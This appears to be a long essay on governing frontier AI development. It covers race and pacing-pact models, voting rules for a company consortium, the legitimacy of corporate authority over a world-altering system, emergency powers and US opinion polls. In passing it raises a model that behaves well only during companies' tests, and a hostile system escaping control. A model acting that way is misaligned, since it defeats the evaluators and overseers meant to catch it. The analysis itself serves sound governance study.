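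Subversion appears when one side is well ahead. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both pause, the laggard races alone at costs between about 1.4 and 3.6. In a column for The New Indian Express, the policy professional Aditya Sinha reads Amodei's September proposal as a plan for this regime, in which China is expected to keep going and chip restrictions are meant to hold it back. He objects that the laggard in the model stops when it fears catastrophe more, and that a chip shortage doesn't produce that fear. The formulas support him on this point, since a wider gap slightly raises the cost at which the laggard would give up. But a wider gap also makes the laggard less likely to win, which is presumably what Amodei wants from the restrictions.

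*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that falling behind drives players toward unsafe moves. In its repeated game, a safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half, and players competed for 4 points a round and a final prize of 100. If companies behave like these players, the member most likely to break a pact is the one in last place, and the leaders have the least reason to watch that member's progress.

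### When a pacing pact holds

Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why two companies that would both rather stop might fail to.

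Even without a court or regulator to enforce a pact, its members can threaten to resume racing if anyone cheats. Suppose they face the same choice every round, and the first breach ends the pact permanently. Let C be what a company earns per round when all keep the pact, N what it earns per round when all race, and D what it earns in the round in which it cheats. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a unit of profit one round later. It is lower when a company is impatient or doubts that there will be another round.

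A company that keeps the pact earns C in every round, which is worth C/(1 − δ) in total. A cheater earns D once and N from then on, worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping the pact is at least as good when

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

With C = 6, N = 3 and D = 10, the threshold is 4/7, or 0.57. A company that values the next round at 95% of this one, and sees a 10% chance that the game will end before then, has a discount factor of about 0.86 and would keep to the pact. If cheating brings in 100 instead of 10, the threshold rises to 94/97, or 0.97, and the same company would cheat. Economists use this condition to explain why price cartels hold or collapse. A pacing pact would have a different purpose from a price cartel, but the law may or may not treat it differently.

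Fast progress makes the pact harder to sustain in two ways. It raises D, because a few months' head start is worth more, and it lowers δ, because few rounds may be left. Askell and colleagues made a similar point in 2019, writing that rapid development could turn a repeated game into something closer to a one-shot game.

The formula also assumes that the others can punish a cheater by pushing its earnings down to N. A lasting lead weakens that punishment. If the cheater still earns 5 a round after the pact collapses, instead of 3, the threshold rises from 0.57 to 0.8. If it earns 6, the threshold reaches 1, and no amount of patience can sustain the pact. Even an uncertain lead can remove the deterrent. Suppose cheating has some chance of securing 10 a round forever and otherwise leads back to 3. Once that chance reaches 43%, the cheater expects to earn at least 6 a round afterwards, so the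 threat of retaliation no longer deters it.

A decisive lead removes the threat of retaliation. The company that owned the new system could disable the other four companies' programs, along with everyone else's, and they would have no later round in which to retaliate. The threat might therefore sustain an agreement about pace (level 3) as long as no member gets far ahead, but it can't enforce a decision about the use of a world-altering system (level 5).

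### What the members can see

The simple formula assumes that everyone notices cheating by the end of the round. If detection takes four rounds, the cheater collects a payoff of 10 four times before the punishment starts, and the required discount factor rises from 0.57 to 0.87.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model the effect of such delays in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written in response to Amodei's September essay. Two companies can each advance at any speed from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and it can happen only when the more advanced company is ahead of safety research. When the risk of disaster is low, the companies cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. When the risk is high, racing at every stage is not an equilibrium, because a leader does better by slowing down for a while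 even if its rival won't. At intermediate risk, the companies could settle into either racing or a permanent joint slowdown, depending on what each expects of the other. A consortium could help in that case merely by giving them a shared expectation.

If each company sees the other's progress immediately, and the danger never becomes so great that the threat to race stops being credible, a pact to keep pace with safety research holds exactly when pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. This condition has no temptation term like D, because the rival responds before a cheater can profit. But companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival can learn of progress late, and that delay restores the temptation to cheat. If safety research moves at half speed and a rival needs six months to notice, a cheater gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed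 work. The rival can't close that gap, because it can at best match the cheater's speed. At intermediate levels of danger, the pact holds only if the delay is shorter than some limit.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for embedded evaluators, who could shorten the delay by reporting on internal models before release. This is the best argument in the formal literature for using inspection to support pacing. Outside observation would be a poor substitute. Sinha notes that satellites could count the missiles limited by the Cold War arms treaties, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

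Faster detection can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If detection is slow enough, both may race forever, although each would stop if the other did. Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that the rival is a type that will never stop. Fast detection now tempts a company to wait until it sees the other stop. In one of their examples, each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Speeding up detection first destroys the equilibrium in which both stop at once, and detection must then become about four times faster still before a company benefits from stopping first.

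False alarms can also end a pact. If the pact ends for good at the first reported breach, and inspectors wrongly report one in 5% of rounds, it will last about 20 rounds on average even if everybody is honest. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can keep a misunderstanding from starting a cycle of distrust. But forgiveness also reduces the penalty for cheating, so it works best when inspectors are rarely wrong.

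*Racing to the Precipice* seems to support the opposite advice about openness because it models a different situation. Its teams learn how close their rivals are and cannot respond to a broken promise, whereas the teams in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* learn whether a rival is keeping to the agreed pace. An evaluator who certified that each member was within the limit, without disclosing who was ahead, would provide most of the benefit of openness with less of the danger.

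### How many members must agree

In the models so far, the companies know the risks and differ only in their incentives. But companies may also mean well and misjudge a system. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members care only about the common good, but where each can act alone in a way that affects everyone. If they all follow their own judgment, someone acts more often than is best for the group, because only one member has to overrate the action. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

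Suppose that using an AI system would be a mistake, and that each of five companies independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. If any one of them can use it alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If all five must agree, the chance that they use it is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

The second figure is much too optimistic, because the companies' errors won't be independent. They use similar training methods, run many of the same tests and hire from the same small group of researchers. A model that had learned to behave well during one company's tests might also behave well during the others'. If a shared mistake causes all five companies to err together 5% of the time, requiring unanimity still leaves a risk of at least 5%. In the table, each company still errs 10% of the time, and the middle column assumes that half of these errors come from the shared mistake.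 The last column covers the opposite case, in which using the system would be right and each company has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing.

| Who must agree | Wrong step taken, independent errors | Wrong step taken, with a shared mistake | Right step blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 28% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |

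Unanimity blocks the right step 41% of the time. For the five companies, the right step might be to disable a hostile system before it spreads, and refusing could be as irreversible as a mistaken attack. If right and wrong proposals are equally common and errors are independent, unanimity does better than a majority vote only when a wrong step does at least 47 times as much harm as a missed opportunity. That may well be true of a world-altering system but is unlikely for ordinary releases, so a consortium could reasonably use different rules at levels 4 and 5.

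When the members share a mistake, the fourth and fifth votes add almost no protection, and the group would gain more from a member who thinks differently. Likewise, auditors with different methods are less likely to miss the same flaw, which is one reason to let each company pick its own auditor, as the White House accord does.

A unanimity rule doesn't prevent the unilateralist's curse if one member can still run the system alone, or if a capable developer never joined. Critics also doubt that the curse is common enough to justify giving everyone a veto. The blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't support their principle of conformity, under which people should hold back when others in their position would not act. Many valuable discoveries and reforms began with someone who ignored a consensus, but most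 of those people could have reversed course if they had been wrong.

### Whose losses count

Even companies that judge the danger perfectly may accept more of it than the public would. Suppose that using a system brings a benefit B if all goes well and a loss L if it ends in disaster, and that the chance of disaster is p. Someone who weighs only expected gains and losses goes ahead if (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which is the same as saying that

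p < B / (B + L)

A company that stands to gain 1 and lose 3 will accept a risk of up to 25%. For society as a whole, the benefit might be 10, since customers and patients gain as well as shareholders, but the loss might be 1,000. Society should accept a risk of no more than about 1%. At a risk of 10%, the company has an expected gain of 0.6, while society has an expected loss of 91.

The gap exists because a company can't lose more than it has. Askell and colleagues observe that companies may give too little weight to catastrophic failures if their liability is limited by what they can pay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* builds in the same limit, since a disaster costs the two companies only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to slow down. Many people at AI companies do care about it, and for an executive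 who expects that a disaster would kill them, L is larger than the company's financial loss.

Competition widens the gap. If a company believes that a rival is about to use a similar system, and that half of the risk will therefore exist whatever it does, it holds itself responsible for only the other half. The highest risk it will accept then rises from 25% to 40%. A pact that actually restrained the rival would lower that limit back to 25%.

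The consortium could go further by making its members share the profits. If five companies split the gain of 1 equally and each would lose 3 in a disaster, each would accept a risk of up to 0.2/3.2, or about 6%. That is much lower than 25%, but still six times the risk society would accept in this example. More votes wouldn't help, because unanimity protects against errors of judgment, and here all five companies would be judging correctly by the same standard.

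The 1% figure depends on how highly one values the benefits. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases within a few years might put society's gain at 100 instead of 10, and would then accept a risk of about 9%. A company with 1 to gain would have a limit of 1% only if it faced a loss of about 100, more than 30 times what it can lose. Fines and lawsuits can't impose a loss that large because they can't collect more than the company has, so the people who would bear the rest of the loss would need a say before the company acted.

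## Whether a company consortium could rightly claim authority

Asking the public for its views would still leave open who makes the final decision. The companies might claim that right because they know most about the systems they build, or because they would produce the best results. Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, explains the political philosopher David Estlund's distinction between legitimacy and authority. A state has legitimacy if it may issue and enforce commands, and it has authority if its commands create duties. In the invented case, the consortium might order the owner to lock its system away. Legitimacy would permit the other four companies to enforce the order with a shared off switch, while authority would give the owner a duty to comply even if it thought the order mistaken.

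### The argument from expertise and results

The most promising argument for the companies comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Under his "service conception", which *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* summarizes, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. People must be able to assess the authority's track record, but they don't need to understand its reasoning. For example, a hospital has good reason to avoid AI systems that give dangerous medical advice. If the hospital judges systems correctly 70% of the time on its own, and would be right 90% of the time by following a standards body, it should follow the body even when they disagree, because following it only when they agree would leave the hospital at 70%.

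Raz's argument also supports binding decisions among the companies themselves. In the Trust regime of the race models, a consortium that held every developer to a pause would help each one do what it already has reason to do. The consortium would need no special wisdom, because the benefit comes from acting together.

Raz's argument is much weaker at level 5. A hospital can compare a standards body's advice with years of results, but nobody could check how well five companies use world-altering systems, since the first use might be irreversible. The argument also concerns directives that people follow. If the consortium disabled every rival AI program on earth, it would be acting on the users of those programs without giving them any directive to follow.

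Another argument is that an institution's legitimacy depends only on how just its outcomes are. Five companies that reliably prevented disasters might then have a better claim to authority than a slow or incompetent parliament. Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability* takes this argument seriously but points out that it needs an independent standard for judging outcomes and a way to detect failure. Companies that chose the benchmarks, ran the tests and graded the results would provide neither. A good safety record also wouldn't show that they had weighed other people's gains and losses fairly.

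### Why knowing best isn't enough

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them authority. He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, who had defended giving economists more political power.

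In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund thinks a claim to authority can be justified, but that expertise justifies it only if the claim to expertise is generally acceptable, meaning that no reasonable citizen could doubt it. Caplan replies in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory justification than "because there are more of us", and he suspects that Estlund's test is close to a circular defense of democracy.

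Caplan has a point, since a majority can be ignorant or cruel. But his point supports the companies' claim only if they know best, and the decision isn't purely technical. Their engineers may know better than anyone how likely a system is to escape control, but building AI models gives nobody special knowledge of whether a 1% risk of catastrophe is worth taking for faster medical progress. *Political Authority and Expertise* argues more generally that political decisions often concern complex issues on which no sufficiently robust expertise exists. A reasonable person might also trust the engineers' judgment but doubt that a company with billions at stake would report it candidly, and on Estlund's test that doubt is enough to defeat the claim.

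The objection in *Authority and Expertise* accepts that there are experts in politics, but gives them authority only as a remedy for other people's unreliability. The remedy fails if people have much the same problem deciding which experts to trust. Citizens who can't tell whether an AI system is safe may be equally unable to tell whether the companies' assurances are honest, or which of five disagreeing companies to believe. Outside researchers can help with published standards by repeating the tests, but they couldn't do so for a secret system in a few days.

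### A say for those affected

According to a common democratic principle, people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Taken literally, this is too broad. American interest rates affect borrowers in Brazil, but few people think Brazilians should vote on them. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, a discussion of the philosopher Tom Christiano's work, argues that the principle doesn't justify global democracy because countries don't yet depend on one another deeply enough. A world-altering system could remove that reason, since a single decision about it might determine how everybody lives. The principle is therefore a much stronger objection to a consortium at level 5 than to one that publishes testing standards.

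It would be hard to give people a say over such a system. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) notes that people can deliberate about tradeoffs only if they can know them in advance, which isn't possible at the frontier. The paper also describes the view that AGI is the next stage of history and the companies are its necessary stewards. People who accept this view will argue about how the companies should govern, perhaps without ever asking whether they should.

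On Philip Pettit's account of freedom, a consortium with sole control of a decisive system would dominate everyone else, even if the companies behaved well and never used it. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which requires that no one have the power to interfere arbitrarily in a person's life, whether or not they use it. A tenant whose landlord can evict her on a whim is unfree even if he is kind, because she depends on his staying kind. Pettit's remedy is for citizens to share equally in controlling those in power, but a vote among five companies gives outsiders no control.

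Letting the other four companies block the owner is less of a problem than letting them authorize it to act, because a veto reduces the owner's power over everyone else. If their votes can authorize the owner to act, the five together hold the uncontrolled power that worries Pettit. Blocking can still harm people, since a consortium that kept a medical system off the market could leave patients with nobody to appeal to.

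### Standards for institutions above the state

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) offer a test of legitimacy that is less demanding than global democracy. They wrote it for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, which make rules across borders without being governments. They doubt that the consent of states could be enough, because dictatorships have no legitimacy to pass on and weak democracies can hardly refuse. Global democracy isn't available either, because the world has no political structure or shared public debate to support it.

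They combine several standards instead. An institution should normally have the ongoing consent of democratic states. It must also meet a standard they call minimal moral acceptability, which rules out persistent violations of the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. Comparative benefit requires that no feasible alternative would do significantly more good. Integrity requires that an institution's conduct match its stated procedures and goals. They say the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Program for Iraq failed this last standard, because more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

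Accountability requires standards, information about whether the institution meets them, and someone able to penalize it if it doesn't. The institution must also be accountable to the right people. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. A consortium could likewise be highly accountable, but only to its members' shareholders. Outsiders must therefore be able to dispute who oversees the institution and by what standards, which also requires information. If the institution keeps refusing to provide it, they have reason to suspect that it is hiding something.

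The table applies these standards to a consortium at the two ends of the scale.

| Standard | Level 1: shared information and standards | Level 5: use of a world-altering system |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of democratic states | Matters little while the standards are only advice | Essential, but hard to obtain within days |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Easy to meet | One decision could endanger people's security and subsistence worldwide |
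| Comparative benefit | Plausible, since members have models and test results that others lack | Depends on whether governments could decide as well in time |
| Integrity | Outsiders can compare promises with conduct over several years | There is no earlier conduct to examine |
| Accountability | Governments can replace the standards or regulate members | Nobody may be able to impose a cost afterwards |
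| Transparency | Members can publish their methods and results | Secrecy may prevent theft of the system but also hides the decision |

A well-run consortium could pass at level 1. The verdict begins to change at level 3, where the consortium's decisions first determine what other people receive. A pause delays useful treatments as well as dangers, and a release rule at level 4 can shut a rival out of the market. The consortium could pass at those levels only if democratic states consented, in practice through legislation, and outsiders had a way to contest its decisions.

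At level 5, the test may be too lenient. Buchanan and Keohane ask less of global institutions than of states partly because those institutions generally don't wield coercive power. A consortium that could disable every rival AI program would have great coercive power, so people could reasonably demand at least as much of it as of a government.

Most of Rost's own framework for AI systems in governing roles overlaps with these standards. It also requires that identifiable human institutions be able to override or dissolve the authority with the capabilities they already have. A legislature can end a standards body's legal powers by repealing a statute, but it couldn't stop a world-altering system if only the owner's engineers knew how.

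Rost also explains how several safeguards can fail together. A central bank's reasoning may be opaque, but its leaders still have to answer legislators' questions, and politicians can replace them. These checks work because outsiders can see for themselves whether inflation is on target. If only the companies, with help from the system itself, could tell what the system was doing, outsiders would have no basis for asking good questions or imposing penalties.

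### Substitutes for a democratic mandate

Customers can influence a company by switching to a competitor. This gives the most influence to those who spend the most and none to people who don't use AI but would be affected by the company's decisions. A consortium would weaken this influence, because customers can't punish a decision by switching if all the companies have agreed to it. At level 5, the companies may not have any customers.

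Employees can refuse to work on a system, leak a plan or resign. They understand the danger, and companies can't easily replace them. But most also own shares or options. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic reduced the influence of profit-focused shareholders but left their missions exposed to others who want profit, including staff with equity and the large technology companies whose resources the two companies need. Employees' refusals will also matter less as AI systems take over more of their work.

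Independent directors can overrule an executive, and structures such as Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation can reduce investors' control of a board. But these directors owe their duties to a company or its mission, and the public can't remove them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its author calls a work in progress, adds that nobody designed or tested corporate governance for political power. It warns that a chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once the company had AGI.

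Delegation by statute is the only one of these substitutes that provides a genuine mandate, because elected representatives can grant it, limit it and take it back. Legislatures already delegate monetary policy to central banks. Rost cites Paul Tucker's conditions for such delegation: a clear and limited mandate, transparency, and explicit constraints on its scope. A statute could also confine the companies to giving advice. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a proprietary risk score to inform criminal sentences but not to determine them. Similarly, the companies could report what a system can do, and a public official could decide how to respond.

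A mandate by statute has two weaknesses. Buchanan and Keohane observe that voters' influence fades as each official delegates to the next, until it is only nominal. A legislature also can't delegate power it doesn't have. The United States Congress could let a consortium decide which models Americans may buy, but it couldn't give the consortium a right to disable programs in Brazil or India.

### Worldwide shareholding

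*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government safety rules, with shares open to individuals, funds and governments around the world. In the single-company version, governments help an "AGI Corp" take the lead, and it may buy up its competitors. Any one country's holding might be capped at 20%. The United States would promise not to nationalize the company, and the company would put some data centers abroad to make seizure harder.

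In Bostrom's illustration, anyone could buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares would carry 10 votes and Class C shares 1,000, and both might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Founders could receive Class C shares. If those made up 1% of all shares and the rest were Class A, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom stresses that the numbers are only examples and that he would like profits and votes to be spread widely.

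He argues that this would be fairer than a project run by the American government, which would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and foreigners had none, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for global stock ownership at between 0.90 and 0.92. Taxes on the companies' profits would spread the gains further.

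Bostrom also considers property rights more dependable than international agreements. Britain helped the United States build the atomic bomb under written promises of continued cooperation, but Congress ended its access to the technology in 1946. By contrast, the American Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it.

The Gini comparison is weaker than it looks because Bostrom applies it only to a project confined to one country. When a fraction of humanity shares a project equally, the coefficient is 1 minus that fraction. The United States and the European Union together have roughly a tenth of the world's population, so a project shared equally among their people would have a coefficient of about 0.90, as good as Bostrom's best estimate for shareholding. Such a project might be much harder to arrange, but the fairness argument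 alone doesn't favor shareholding over it.

Under either plan, billions of people would have no vote. Bostrom admits that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, but thinks they would have even less under most realistic alternatives. He suggests that governments or charities could buy shares on their behalf. Poor shareholders might also need to sell their shares and lose their votes, whereas citizens can't sell their right to vote. Many people who own shares through funds don't vote those shares themselves. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about 25% of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Bostrom compares this to citizens electing representatives, but citizens can vote representatives out, and each citizen's vote counts equally.

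Another objection, from Wei Dai, is that the model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction (summarized in Algon, 2025, *Open Global Investment*). In a discussion of a later version of the paper, Bostrom replies that these people acted under the existing rules and that governments shouldn't confiscate their gains afterwards. He would accept higher taxes on enormous fortunes, for example an extra 10% on incomes above a trillion dollars.

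A commenter in the same discussion objects that most people don't want superintelligence and haven't consented to the risk. Bostrom answers that the paper compares ways of governing AGI development and doesn't address whether anyone should develop it. That is a fair account of the paper's scope, but it leaves the consent of non-owners unresolved. He also says his conviction isn't especially high and that he intends the model for an intermediate stage, before full superintelligence. The model could give more people a share of the profits and some influence over the companies, but it wouldn't give shareholders a right to take an irreversible risk on behalf of people who own no shares.

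The model's best feature for controlling power is what Bostrom calls a dual veto, under which a system would go ahead only if both the company and its host government agreed. This offers more protection than a vote among companies, provided that the company and the government can't easily pressure or bribe each other.

### Whether governments have a better claim

Defenders of the companies can correctly reply that governments have no mandate from foreigners either, and that some governments have none from their own citizens. Buchanan and Keohane accept that democracies tend to disregard the interests of people abroad. Government control also doesn't guarantee democratic control. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Harry Truman didn't know about it while he was vice president.

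These facts weaken the states' claim at level 5 without strengthening the companies'. In a democracy, millions of citizens can still replace their leaders, and courts can restrain them. Forethought roughly compares how many people's views different arrangements represent. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million citizens multiplies the number by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only about ten more. Five chief executives are barely better than one ruler on this measure, although it doesn't account for how much influence each person has.

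Forethought favors a coalition of democracies if the first AGI project might become a de facto world government. Member countries would have fixed, weighted votes, so that none could gain power by rapidly multiplying its citizens, including digital ones. Forethought also expects that if a private company built AGI first, its home government would probably take over anyway, in haste and without partners. These conclusions apply only to the world-government scenario and aren't an overall verdict.

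The case for a consortium is stronger when the alternative is a dictatorship. A government that its citizens can't remove has no mandate, so the choice between it and a consortium would depend on which was more likely to respect human rights and give up the power. The companies might well be the better choice on those grounds. But that would only justify keeping the system from a dictator, which the companies could do by giving control to a coalition of democracies.

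### Emergency authority

In the invented case, the companies have only a few days, and no coalition may be ready. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution might fail some of their standards and still be legitimate if no feasible alternative existed, the situation without it were grim enough, and it had the means and the will to correct its failings. They also warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution has a duty merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Similarly, having the only system that could stop a threat doesn't by itself give a company the right to use it.

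Rost uses the Roman dictatorship to show how a state can grant emergency power and take it back. The Senate could appoint a dictator for at most six months to preserve the constitution but not to change it. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus resolved a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. The office worked as long as other Romans could monitor the dictator and punish him for overstaying. Rost reports that emergency powers in the twentieth century often outlasted the emergencies because the means of ending the powers were weaker than the means of granting them.

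A public authority should declare the emergency, or at least confirm it within hours, just as Roman dictators did not appoint themselves. Otherwise a company could build a dangerous system and then cite the danger as grounds for more power. The consortium's powers would also have to expire much sooner than a Roman dictator's, which lasted up to six months. They might lapse after 72 hours unless an outside body renewed them.

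The limit on scope matters even more, because the effects of an irreversible act remain after the powers expire. The companies could freeze the system, secure its weights, warn likely targets and repair weaknesses that a hostile system might exploit. They couldn't disable other people's programs or seize control of foreign networks without a decision by a public authority. This rule would do harm if a competitor's system really were about to strike and only a preemptive attack could stop it. But companies could easily believe that a rival is weeks away without being able to verify it, and an exception for that belief would allow most of the acts the limit exists to prevent.

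Review would need to begin while the powers were in use. The European Union gives national parliaments eight weeks to object to draft laws, which is far too long for a decision due in days. A standing panel of officials and independent engineers could instead receive the test results immediately and have the power to order a stop. The panel's orders could be enforced through a scheme Bostrom suggests, in which several countries hold cryptographic keys and data centers run only while enough of those countries send a signed message. If nine countries held keys and the data centers needed four messages, any six countries could shut them down by withholding their messages. Bostrom intends this to protect investors from expropriation, but it could also let governments stop a system without the owner's help. Afterwards, a full public inquiry could examine the records and impose penalties for false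 claims of emergency.

Without such arrangements, the companies might still be morally permitted to act in a desperate case, as a passer-by may break down a door to rescue a child from a fire. In Estlund's terms, this permission covers one act and creates no duty for others to obey. Desperation would also be a poor excuse for companies that had foreseen the emergency. Their leaders have been writing about such systems since at least 2018, so the companies have had time to ask legislatures whom to contact in an emergency and what they may do before they get a response.

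## What surveys and public consultations show

Pollsters asked Americans about AI many times in 2025 and 2026, mostly about trust in AI companies, support for regulation or the speed of development. Readers can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Only a few pollsters asked who should make decisions about AI. None of the surveys discussed here included a question about a standing body of AI companies, let alone one that could decide how to use a world-altering system.

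### Trust in the companies

The usual baseline is *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. According to Packt, a technology publisher, 41% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in tech companies, compared with 26% for the federal government, and about one in five answered "don't know". MIT Technology Review's *Americans want to regulate AI but don't trust anyone to do it* reports that no institution had the trust of more than half the respondents.

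Most Americans still distrust both companies and the government on AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23, found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it effectively. Pew's wording differs from Zhang and Dafoe's, so the percentages can't be compared directly, but companies did somewhat better than the government in both surveys.

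Distrust of companies was also 59% in 2024, while distrust of the government rose from 62%. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that the share with little or no confidence in the government rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in the meantime, so many people were probably judging the current administration. An AI regulator meant to last for decades can't rely on trust that changes with the administration.

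Fear of the technology industry has grown more clearly. In 2019, 35% of voters told Fox News that Big Tech was the greater threat to the country's future, and 58% chose big government. *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, a later Fox News report, put Big Tech at 52% and big government at 47%. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of adults said AI companies were encouraging AI's use to "give themselves more power". But 71% said the companies were trying to achieve scientific and medical advances, so many people believe both.

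Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Gallup and Bentley University asked about businesses in general, so the figure covers banks that buy chatbots as well as the companies that train them. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41% in a year.

### Support for regulation

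The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 American adults between June 16 and July 19, 2026. According to its topline report, *Artificial Intelligence*, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. Even among Republicans, 58% said too little. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of adults said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69% in April 2025.

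Such questions leave "regulation" undefined. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) is more useful because the polling firm asked about specific powers. It surveyed 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19. Of these, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. Both powers belong to level 4. The board that Hassabis proposed could satisfy those who want independent review if its members were truly independent, but those who want risky systems blocked supported giving that power to the government.

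People who want more AI regulation don't necessarily trust the government to do it well. About as many Americans doubt that it can as want more regulation. People who distrust AI companies don't necessarily support a federal regulator either. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favors regulation, cites an August 2023 YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026). The poll found that 82% of voters didn't trust tech executives to regulate themselves, but only 56% said they would support a federal agency to regulate AI.

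### Support for slowing down

Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports on a December 2025 Fox News poll that asked voters about the speed of AI development. Two more polls followed within weeks of Amodei's September 2026 call for pacing. Reuters and Ipsos ran one, which The Straits Times covered in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC ran the other, which Labow (2026) summarizes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The table compares these polls with Pew's earlier result.

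| Poll | Dates and American sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, in Balara | December 12–15, 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23, 2026; 5,119 adults | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly |
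| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Four days ending September 20, 2026; 1,277 adults | Slowing AI development would be a good or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 24–28, 2026; 2,140 adults | AI in the United States is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

The companies' calls for a slowdown in September seem to have changed few minds. About as many people thought AI was moving too fast after Amodei's essay as before it, although 69% told Reuters and Ipsos that they had followed news of the calls. Most Americans already held the view that the companies' leaders were adopting. However, Pew recorded 16% as unsure, which makes a small shift hard to detect.

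People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting somebody to slow it down, and support was lower when Reuters and Ipsos asked about a slowdown directly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Together, these views are close to Amodei's plan and depend on the same uncertain assumptions about China.

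These results support pacing (level 3) but provide no evidence that people want AI companies to set the pace together.

### Who should decide

Fox News came closer to that question in December by asking voters who should oversee AI. Balara reports that 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten thought nobody should regulate it. The industry's lead over the states is within the 3-point margin of error. The ranking also depends on the poll's division of government into three options, which together received 61%.

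The Fox question doesn't distinguish individual self-regulation from joint authority. A respondent who chose the industry may have meant that each company should supervise its own products, which wouldn't let four companies overrule a fifth.

The September CBS poll found that people wanted companies and the government to share responsibility for AI and doubted that companies would manage it responsibly by themselves. An industry body under a federal regulator, like FINRA, would fit these views, but a government agency that asks companies for advice would fit them equally well. The AP-NORC poll found little confidence in the politicians who would choose between these designs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But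 39% trusted neither major party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one.

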